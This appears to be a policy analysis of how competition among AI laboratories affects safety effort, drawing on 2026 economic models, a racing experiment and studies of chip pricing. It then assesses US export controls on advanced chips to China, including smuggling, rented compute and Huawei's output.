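Exporters on both sides, from Nvidia to China's refiners, gain from mutual dependence. China buys between a third and a half of the world's semiconductors. The Cairo Review lists the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA among the companies hurt by chip controls.

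Economic separation benefits companies that make substitutes, such as Huawei and rare-earth refiners outside China. MP Materials has revived its Californian refinery with help from the US Defense Department, Lynas is building a plant in the United States, and Solvay is expanding in France. Chinese restrictions helped raise the price of the main magnet material by 40 per cent in 2025, to $88,000 a tonne, so any refiner outside China could earn about $25,000 more on each tonne it sold.

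Fordham observes that groups that gain when trade falls may promote political conflict to reduce it. Makers of substitutes have this motive, because lasting peace would expose them to cheaper or better imports and weaken their case for public money.

A deal that traded chips for limits on training would let Nvidia regain Chinese customers, but if the limits also applied to American laboratories, Nvidia could lose more than those customers brought in. It would do best if it could sell to China without any limits on training.

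## How much competition reduces safety effort in models and experiments

The two-laboratory example shows why competitors may hurry, but its numbers are invented, so it can't tell us how much a race reduces safety. In 2026 researchers published several models meant to estimate this, along with an experiment in which people competed for money in a small technology race. The results range from a race making catastrophe about thirteen times as likely to competition making products safer.

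### A race of 18 months or a rule that takes 69

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories trying to build AI that outperforms human experts in every field. The race starts once AI can do the work of a machine-learning engineer, and Gan calls the time from then to the finish the takeoff period. Racing laboratories devote 50 per cent of their compute to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers, and their takeoff period lasts 18 months.

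Cutting capability research delays the finish by less than one might expect. Compute doubles every six months, so a slower laboratory does its later research with more chips. Research also has diminishing returns, since four times the compute only doubles its pace. If a laboratory spends x per cent of its compute on capability research, its takeoff period lasts T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + (2^(18/12) − 1) × √(50/x)

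Halving the research share from x = 50 to x = 25 delays the finish by only about four months. At x = 50, the square root is 1 and T is 18 months. At x = 25, the square root is 1.414, so the right-hand side is 1 + 1.828 × 1.414 = 3.586. Since 2^1.842 = 3.586, T is 12 × 1.842 = 22.1 months.

Delay reduces risk in this model because it gives safety researchers more time to learn. The risk rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. At full speed, three-quarters of the risk comes in roughly the last three months. Gan adds up the monthly risks over the takeoff period and defines the value of a month as how much one more month of delay would reduce that total.

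In a race among three laboratories, finishing a month sooner raises a laboratory's expected payoff by 2.75 per cent. Of this, 0.25 per cent comes from getting the money earlier and 2.5 per cent from a better chance of winning commercial leadership. If one laboratory waits a month, each of the three gets a third of the safety benefit it would get if all of them waited, but the one that waits considers only its own benefit. It therefore waits only if the full benefit is at least three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent. A common rule that delays all three leaves their chances of winning unchanged and gives each the full benefit, so waiting is worthwhile whenever that benefit is above 0.25 per cent, a threshold 33 times lower.

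| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one research share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
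| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

(The 37 months follow from the formula above.)

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The share of that gap explained by the contest for the prize depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, the risk falls from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. If Gan first makes each laboratory count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A laboratory that counts a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private reward for speed, including the prize.

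### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's figures describe a scenario and do not estimate the real risk. The 18 months, 75 per cent and three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose to spend half their compute on research. As Gan acknowledges, this choice almost guarantees that the contest matters in the model. The strength needed is not extreme, though, because a laboratory a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win the prize only 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were level.

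With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 per cent. The calibration fails if the chance at full speed is below about 12 per cent, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push laboratories past a 50 per cent research share. That range may be relevant because median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff. The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. If Gan keeps the strength of the contest fixed for such short periods, the laboratories race even harder.

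A research share of 0.06 per cent would not amount to a ban, because compute would grow nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months. By the end, that share would exceed all the compute the laboratory had at the start. Even so, few governments would impose such a rule, and the version that adds at most 12 months is closer to what advocates of pacing propose. That version lowers the risk from 75 to 47 per cent, a large improvement but still far from safe.

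All of these benefits require researchers to learn something useful while they wait. In the model, half of normal safety progress needs time but no compute. If safety knowledge did not grow, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and laboratories would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan also leaves out revenue from customers, so laboratories in the model lose no income when they move chips into research. Real laboratories do lose income, which gives them an additional reason for restraint.

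### Audits, lone restraint and open publication

Safety audits alone do not slow the race in Gan's model. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies promised in September 2026 to have internal controls and outside audits. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each laboratory still gains as much from hurrying as it did before.

If audits led every laboratory to devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety instead of 5, the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The laboratories would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their compute, all that remained after safety, which would offset part of the reduction in risk. A common rule with the same share for safety would reduce the risk to 4.1 per cent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, faster racing would again offset part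 of the benefit, in this case between a quarter and a third.

A reduction of 21 percentage points is still worth having, since it is about three-quarters of the reduction under the common rule with a 12-month limit, and audits are much easier to agree on. The conclusion about speed also follows directly from Gan's assumption that the accord leaves research shares free. If an auditor's findings persuaded a board to hold back an AI model, that laboratory would slow down, but Gan's analysis does not include this effect.

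If one laboratory adopts the 0.06 per cent share alone, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent instead of speeding up, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. Gan stresses that this reduction in risk is only 27 per cent of what the common rule achieves. But a single laboratory does only a third of the research, so 27 per cent is close to its proportionate share.

Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the same pace as under the common rule if they all immediately published everything they learned about improving capability, because none could then get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In practice, publication would work less well, because laboratories release findings late, keep some secret and cannot hide published ones from foreign rivals. The model's catastrophe is a loss of control over AI, so the result leaves out the risk that criminals would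 misuse published findings.

### When restraint can hold without a law

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. In his model, each laboratory picks one research share and keeps it, so the others cannot respond if one breaks its pledge. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, which makes restraint possible.

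The model has a safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle. The threshold rises at a steady rate, but more slowly than a firm can advance by racing. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

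Suppose that racing raises a firm's own profit by 60 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 30 per cent, and that the threshold rises at half the speed of racing. Profits then grow at 30 per cent a year if both firms race and at 15 per cent if both pace. With a discount rate of 40 per cent and a 20 per cent yearly rate of disaster while racing, racing is worth 1/(0.40 − 0.30 + 0.20), or 3.3 years of current profit, to each firm, and pacing is worth 1/(0.40 − 0.15), or 4 years.

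| Yearly rate of disaster while racing | Stable outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | Racing | Both firms earn more by racing than by pacing |
| 15–30% | Racing or pacing | Both earn more by pacing, but neither gains by slowing down alone |
| Above 30% | Pacing | The leader gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that always races |

The limits depend on how much growth a firm gives up by slowing. When both firms slow to half speed, each loses 15 percentage points of growth, so slowing together is worthwhile if it avoids a disaster rate above 15 per cent. A leader that slows alone loses 30 points, half of 60, because its rival keeps racing. Slowing alone is worthwhile only if the disaster rate is above 30 per cent, and only until the rival catches up.

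Between the two limits, an agreement to pace can be self-enforcing if each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever if the other breaks away. A firm that broke the agreement would get 3.3 years of profit instead of 4. But if both are already racing, neither can end the race by slowing down alone, and the model does not determine which outcome they reach. Starting late can also rule out pacing. When capability is already far above the safety threshold, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and itself be dangerous.

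Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less speed to stay within the threshold. But if danger grows steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

### Why secrecy weakens restraint

The self-enforcing agreement depends on each firm seeing the other's progress immediately, but laboratories train and use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm can then race ahead in secret. When the rival notices and starts racing too, it cannot close the gap because both are moving at full speed.

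With the numbers above and a delay of L years, cheating is worth 6.67 − 3.33 × e^(−0.15L) years of profit. With no delay that is 3.3 years, less than the 4 from pacing. It reaches 4 when the delay is about 18 months, so the agreement holds for any shorter delay. If the disaster rate is 16 per cent instead of 20, cheating is more profitable than pacing once the delay exceeds about three months. Joint pacing would still benefit both firms, but neither could trust the other to stick to it. Even a short period of secrecy can therefore break the agreement when the danger is only just high enough to justify pacing.

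The two economists suggest that evaluators working inside laboratories, such as METR's, could shorten the delay. This would work only if rivals learned what the evaluators saw about a laboratory's progress, so a confidential inspection might improve safety but would not reassure competitors.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the same economists study a race in which a firm that stops can never restart. If the firms learn of each other's progress too slowly, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain. Faster monitoring rules out that outcome, but it may not be enough near the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that verifying research slows development at first but destabilizes the last stage, when one firm is about to break away.

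Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own profits. This assumption makes their results pessimistic, because a company that also cared about harm to the public would find pacing easier to accept. They also assume that there are only two firms and that everyone can see the safety threshold, whereas real laboratories disagree about how much capability current safety methods can handle.

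### Competition over everyday safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies ordinary mistakes instead of catastrophes and finds that competition can increase spending on safety. In its economic model, one company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the supplier and the agencies can pay for extra safety training, which makes such mistakes rarer, with diminishing returns.

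Fewer accidents lower an agency's costs, which helps it win customers from other agencies. Agencies that wanted to maximise their combined profit would ignore this gain, because the other agencies lose those customers, and would spend less on safety. Let m be the number of agencies and γ the similarity of their services, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. An agency's own reward for safety is then (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times the reward to the industry. With five agencies and γ = 0.5, the ratio is 3.5/1.5, or about 2.3.

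Safety spending can exceed the level that maximises the industry's profit without being excessive. If the calculation includes customers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful services, the five agencies' reward for safety is about 7 per cent too small, though it can be too large when their services are close substitutes. Neither comparison counts the direct harm that accidents do to customers.

The supplier may spend too little on safety training, because the training helps every agency but the supplier keeps only part of the benefit. It negotiates its fee with each agency separately, and no agency pays for the help that others receive. Suppose the supplier keeps half of the benefit, and using four times as much data makes its training only twice as effective. It will then collect only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies make up the difference with their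 own training, so their chatbots need not be less safe, but each pays for work that the supplier could have done once for all of them.

In Tsoy's model, more competition cuts the agencies' profits, so each has less to gain from a safer chatbot. Adding agencies to a small market can therefore reduce total safety investment. In a large market, total investment rises because the supplier gains more customers for its safety work.

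Tsoy's result gives little reason to think that rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI makes their models safer. In Tsoy's analysis, safety spending rises when the businesses that use an AI model compete with each other, while competition among AI suppliers lowers fees but leaves safety investment roughly unchanged. Tsoy also assumes that more training data steadily reduces accidents. This is reasonable for offensive answers or bad advice, but not for catastrophes, because a company cannot learn to avoid one from thousands of earlier examples.

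### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed data from 338 participants, recruited online, who raced in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which advanced the company by 1 step, or Unsafe development, which advanced it by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds.

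If both players chose Safe in a round, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had advanced further at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

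In a nine-round race, these rules give a player the following expected payoffs.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | Always Safe against a rival that is always Unsafe | Unsafe once against a rival that is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 | 99 |

A single Unsafe choice against a cautious rival is enough to win the whole prize, and even in the riskiest version it carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. Players therefore have an incentive to take at least one risk, however high the maximum risk is. This may help explain why participants chose Unsafe so often. They did so about 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent.

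Before collecting the data, the two researchers predicted that players would be more cautious at 90 per cent than at 60, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. The researchers later added a 10 per cent version, in which players were less cautious than in the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate difference.

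The rival's last choice mattered more. After both players had chosen Safe, a typical player's chance of choosing Unsafe next might be 50 per cent. The estimates imply that it would be about 65 per cent if the rival had chosen Unsafe instead. This pattern appeared in every version of the analysis that included the rival's last choice.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is much weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 per cent. That estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.11) if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another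 experiment would need to confirm them.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have played without one. The setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt other people too. Players risking a few pounds in a 20-minute session may also behave differently from a company's board.

Research on competition outside AI gives some indirect support. Fernández Domingos and Han review studies of contests and tournaments, which often find that people take more risks when they have little chance of winning or when the winner takes most of the reward. The effect varies with the rules and the competitors. Competition also encourages innovation in some conditions and discourages it in others. But taking a gamble to win a contest is only loosely comparable to testing a product less carefully, so this work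 cannot be used to estimate how much safety a laboratory would give up.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ partly in who bears the losses when something goes wrong. A travel agency bears the losses from its own chatbot's mistakes, so it has a reason to prevent them. In Gan's model a catastrophe ruins three laboratories, but each considers only its own loss. Real catastrophes would also harm the public, and none of these models includes that harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread across many people, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. Unlike a customer who gets bad advice, the victim of a cyberattack may not know whom to blame, because they may never learn which AI model the attacker used.

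Legal liability could make companies count more of the harm they do to others. A company cannot fully pay for a catastrophe, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that liability can still help to prevent one. The same fault in a model might cause either a catastrophe or a smaller accident that the company could pay for. If the company cannot tell in advance which would happen, fear of paying for the smaller accident discourages it from releasing the model. This works only if the law adds to what companies owe. In Tsoy's model, moving an existing liability from the agencies to the supplier changes nothing, because the supplier recovers the cost through higher fees.

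The size of the prize also has a large effect. In Gan's baseline, the prize makes up half of the three laboratories' total potential earnings. Raising that share from a quarter to three-quarters increases the compute that racing laboratories spend on capability research from 8 to 95 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe from 49 to 81 per cent. When only the winner gains, companies may race even at an expected loss, a situation that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the "suicide region". Since today's laboratories share a market, the prize for being first is probably smaller than in those models. It would be larger if the first laboratory to automate its own research could stay ahead permanently.

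More rivals usually mean more risk in these models, as in the earlier one by Armstrong and colleagues. With two laboratories instead of three, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model falls from 75 to 53 per cent, and with four it rises to 81. Going from three laboratories to two reduces the risk about as much as raising every laboratory's safety spending from 5 to 25 per cent. That would be an argument for letting laboratories merge, but the model has no prices or customers and so leaves out what a merger would cost customers. A merger would also give the remaining companies the protection from competition that critics already accuse them of seeking.

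## What chip prices and export controls do to speed and safety

Gan's model and others like it take compute growth as given. But chip makers and governments can change how much compute each developer gets by raising prices, offering discounts or refusing to sell. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies how such changes affect safety.

### Compute that buys both performance and safety

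In their model, developers compete for a single prize. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which helps it avoid a disaster. Its performance p and its safety s are

p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

where Xp is the compute it spends on performance and Xs the compute it spends on safety. A and B measure how productive that compute is, and α and β how quickly results improve as the developer adds more. The last term, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety takes the form of odds, so s = 4 means a four-to-one chance, or 80 per cent, of not causing a disaster. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all the developers' performance. A disaster costs everyone the prize and a further loss.

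If the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely when safety gets much harder as AI gets more powerful (θ greater than α/β), and less likely when θ is below α/β. Cheaper compute has the opposite effect, because multiplying both inputs by c multiplies safety by c^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, a developer that doubles both inputs multiplies its safety by 0.71 when θ = 2 and by 1.19 when θ = 0.5. If the chance of avoiding disaster started at 80 per cent, it would fall to 74 per cent in the first case and rise to 83 per cent in the second.

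When the price of compute changes, developers also change how they divide it, which dampens the effect. Suppose two developers have A = 10 and B = 1, either can cause a disaster, and each would lose as much as the prize is worth in a disaster. When each makes its best choice given what the other does, the chances of disaster are as follows.

| Price of compute for the two developers | Chance of disaster, θ = 2 | Chance of disaster, θ = 0.5 |
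|---|---|---|
| Both pay 1 | 7.4% | 26.9% |
| Both pay 2 | 6.4% | 29.3% |
| One pays 0.5, the other 1 | 7.8% | 25.6% |
| One pays 1, the other 4 | 6.0% | 28.8% |

The two columns start at different levels because of the units, so only the changes within a column are meaningful. Those changes are small, and even doubling the price for everyone moves the risk by only one to two and a half percentage points.

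The last row resembles an export control, since one developer pays four times as much for compute as the other. The developer with cheaper compute becomes slightly safer whatever θ is, because it faces less pressure from its rival. When θ = 2, the risk from the developer with expensive compute falls from 3.8 to 2.7 per cent, because that developer builds a weaker AI that is easier to make safe. When θ = 0.5, the risk from that developer rises from 14.5 to 17.7 per cent, because it can no longer afford as much safety work.

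The outcome therefore depends on θ, whose value for catastrophic risks is unknown. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improve at similar rates as the models grow, but a model's ability to refuse rude requests is a poor guide to whether people can keep control of a much more capable system. They also based their claims on computer solutions of their model for many sets of values, so the claims describe patterns in those solutions and are not proven. Their model leaves out time. More expensive compute would probably delay powerful AI, and in Gan's model delay itself lowers the risk, so a price rise may do more good than the table suggests.

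### Discounts for favoured customers

A modest discount for one developer (third row) increases the risk if safety gets much harder as performance rises, because the favoured developer puts much of the extra compute into winning. A large enough discount reduces the risk. As the developer's price approaches zero, its rivals can no longer compete, and it can spend heavily on safety without losing. This assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that earned more from a more powerful model would have a reason to keep improving performance even without rivals.

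Jensen and colleagues also simulate a supplier that offers half price to one of two developers, where one developer is twice as productive as the other. If the conflict between safety and performance is fairly strong, the discount should go to the more productive developer, since helping the less productive one makes the race closer. If the conflict is very strong, the safest policy is no discount. If the conflict is weak and either developer can cause a disaster, the discount should go to the less productive developer, which would otherwise neglect safety to keep up.

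In the model, giving a chip discount to the most cautious laboratory works reliably only when its rival believes safety is far easier than the cautious laboratory does, and when only the winner can cause a disaster. If "cautious" instead means fearing a disaster more, the discount often does more good when given to the less cautious laboratory. Once ahead, that laboratory has less need to hurry, and the more cautious one will not sacrifice as much safety to catch up as its rival would.

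Suppliers favour some customers. Jensen and colleagues mention Microsoft's cloud partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic similarly help it pay for compute. Helping a laboratory with a reputation for caution does not necessarily make AI safer. A chip maker is unlikely to offer a discount large enough to end the race, because it would lose most of its other customers.

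### What the American controls restrict

Export controls raise the price of compute for the developers they target, who sometimes pay smugglers' prices. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the rules and has repeatedly had to close off ways around earlier ones.

The first major rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in October 2022, covered advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and some chip-making equipment, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Chinese companies could still order chips through affiliates abroad, so a year later BIS required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. In December 2024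 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and tightened the rules on chip manufacturing. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, that package was meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

The January 2026 rule instead set terms for licensed chip sales to China. The White House had just approved such sales of Nvidia's H200. According to the Federal Register (2026), a seller may ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States, and it may not divert factory capacity from American orders. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must test each shipment, but only to confirm what the chips can do.

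Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the 2023 rule left unclear whether a chip in a Malaysian data centre was "for" a Chinese company that rented time on it, and data centres across South-East Asia grew to serve such customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had once advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules. BIS now says the 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along, but lawyers consider that claim contestable.

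The rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or with owners there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much arithmetic the chips can do. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Frontier training runs use 100,000 chips or more, so nobody could train a leading model below the threshold.

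An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a job between sites, because BIS counts linked data centres together. The rule also applies to chips already installed if the operator starts using them for Chinese customers. Chinese companies may still be able to rent smaller amounts of computing power in many unconnected data centres, which would help them answer users' questions but not train large models.

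The same rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American companies. Operators already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and BIS will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), so the rule's full effect will not be visible for months.

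### How much compute reaches China anyway

Export controls have left China far behind in compute, even though they have leaked a great deal. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one analyst used Chinese companies' AI work to estimate demand at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. A colleague who counted the supply, including smuggled chips and rented capacity, got 2.7 million. The agreement is encouraging because they did not compare figures beforehand, although the first analyst admits that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

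Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At about $25,000 a chip, the middle estimate comes to about $16 billion. Amodei had expected traders to be able to hide $1 billion worth of chips but hardly $100 billion, and the true figure seems to lie between the two. Malaysia is one likely route, as Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

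Rented capacity is nearly as important as smuggling. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the think tank IFP expects it to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The shares for smuggling and renting refer to different dates, so they can't be added exactly, but together they suggest that around half of the compute available to Chinese companies has come by routes that Washington has tried to close or is closing.

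Export controls keep Chinese developers from legally buying as many chips as they want at home, even at prices they can afford. Otherwise, they would not pay smugglers or rent distant servers. Some of China's shortage would exist even without the controls, because its laboratories have much less money than American ones.

### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

The most detailed recent estimate of Chinese production comes from an Epoch AI report updated on 24 September 2026. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output is equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's to about 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much compute. Across Epoch's range of estimates, that figure is at most 6 per cent.

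IFP's estimate for Huawei is lower than Epoch's, at 1 to 2 per cent of American output, according to Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. The estimates differ partly because IFP compares Huawei with all American production, while Epoch compares it with Nvidia alone.

Memory limits Huawei more than anything else. Only about 240,000 of its chips in 2026 will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half of the total use a slower kind that suits only some tasks, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the December 2024 rule or have smuggled in since. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. The memory rule thus appears to have worked, though the stockpile delayed its effect by about two years.

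CXMT, the main Chinese memory producer, may devote 100,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. By then processors will be a bigger problem for Huawei than memory, because export controls keep advanced lithography machines out of China and Chinese factories can print circuits only about half as densely as TSMC does. On an optimistic assumption about memory, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

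These comparisons may understate what Huawei's chips can do. Many everyday AI tasks are limited by how fast a chip reads its memory, and by that measure Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's instead of 1 per cent, even if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Huawei also connects thousands of chips into one system to make up for the weakness of each, though it does not publish the figures needed to check how well this works. Huawei's software could improve as Chinese laboratories find faults and the company corrects them, but so far it remains a handicap. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia.

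National totals matter less if China can gather enough chips in one place. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only one laboratory that can match the leading American training runs, much as a nuclear power can deter a rival that has more warheads. CSIS thought China had enough chips for this when the largest American site held about 100,000, but the number needed has since risen. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2. CSIS expected export controls to matter more as training runs grew to millions of chips.

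### Companies that gain and lose

Huawei gains most clearly. It expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, largely because of orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). CXMT and smaller Chinese chip designers such as Cambricon benefit from the same demand.

The controls hurt some Chinese laboratories much more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, while Zhipu (also called Z.AI) and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to Huawei's. The controls barely affect companies that build products on existing models. Few of these companies train their own models, the founder of an education company told AFP (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The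 Straits Times).

Nvidia loses sales to export controls. Customers headquartered in China brought in $7.9 billion, about 8 per cent of its revenue, in the three months to 26 July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). (Huang soon returned as chief executive.) That figure includes products the controls do not cover, and while chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell many of the chips they do cover to other buyers. The loss would be greater if demand elsewhere weakened.

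American laboratories gain from weaker Chinese competitors and from fewer bidders for chips. American cloud companies may also gain, because under the November rule a Malaysian data-centre company needs a licence to import advanced chips, while a qualifying American company in the same town does not. Customers in the region who want Nvidia's chips quickly therefore have a reason to rent from the American company. South-East Asian operators lose from this, and also because they built much of their business on Chinese tenants. The Business Times reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

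### Whether the controls slow Chinese developers

The gap between Chinese and American models has not clearly grown since 2022, as it should have if export controls had held Chinese developers back steadily. Epoch AI measured an average gap of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, from 2023 to about the end of 2025. In April 2026 US government testers put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that the gap had shrunk to between three and five months.

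A stable gap does not rule out effective controls, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. The evidence from Kimi K3 is also disputed. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot denies that the gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's design. If the White House is right, K3 shows how much Chinese laboratories could do while the routes around the controls were open, and is weaker evidence of how they will do once those routes close.

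Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models partly because they lack compute and capital. Chan also described a drive to build nearly every part of the chip supply chain in China. In November Zhipu released a model with 750 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, and said it matched models three to four times that size. Such efficiency gains reduce the effect of the controls, although American laboratories can use them too, as Amodei argued about DeepSeek.

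The best evidence of a slowdown is very recent. Reuters reported in late November, in an article carried by The Business Times, that Zhipu had missed its planned release that month of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American laboratories getting better at blocking distillation. The new limits on rented compute could push the release into 2027. Moonshot has released a major model every six months since July 2025, but expects the interval to stretch to 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. Its next model, Kimi K4, might then appear around mid-2027. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

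A longer interval between releases would widen the average gap even if each new model were as close to the American frontier as the last. Suppose each Moonshot model is four months behind at release. With a release every six months, the gap grows to ten months before the next model arrives and averages seven. With a release every year, it grows to 16 months and averages ten. Doubling the interval would therefore add about three months to the average gap.

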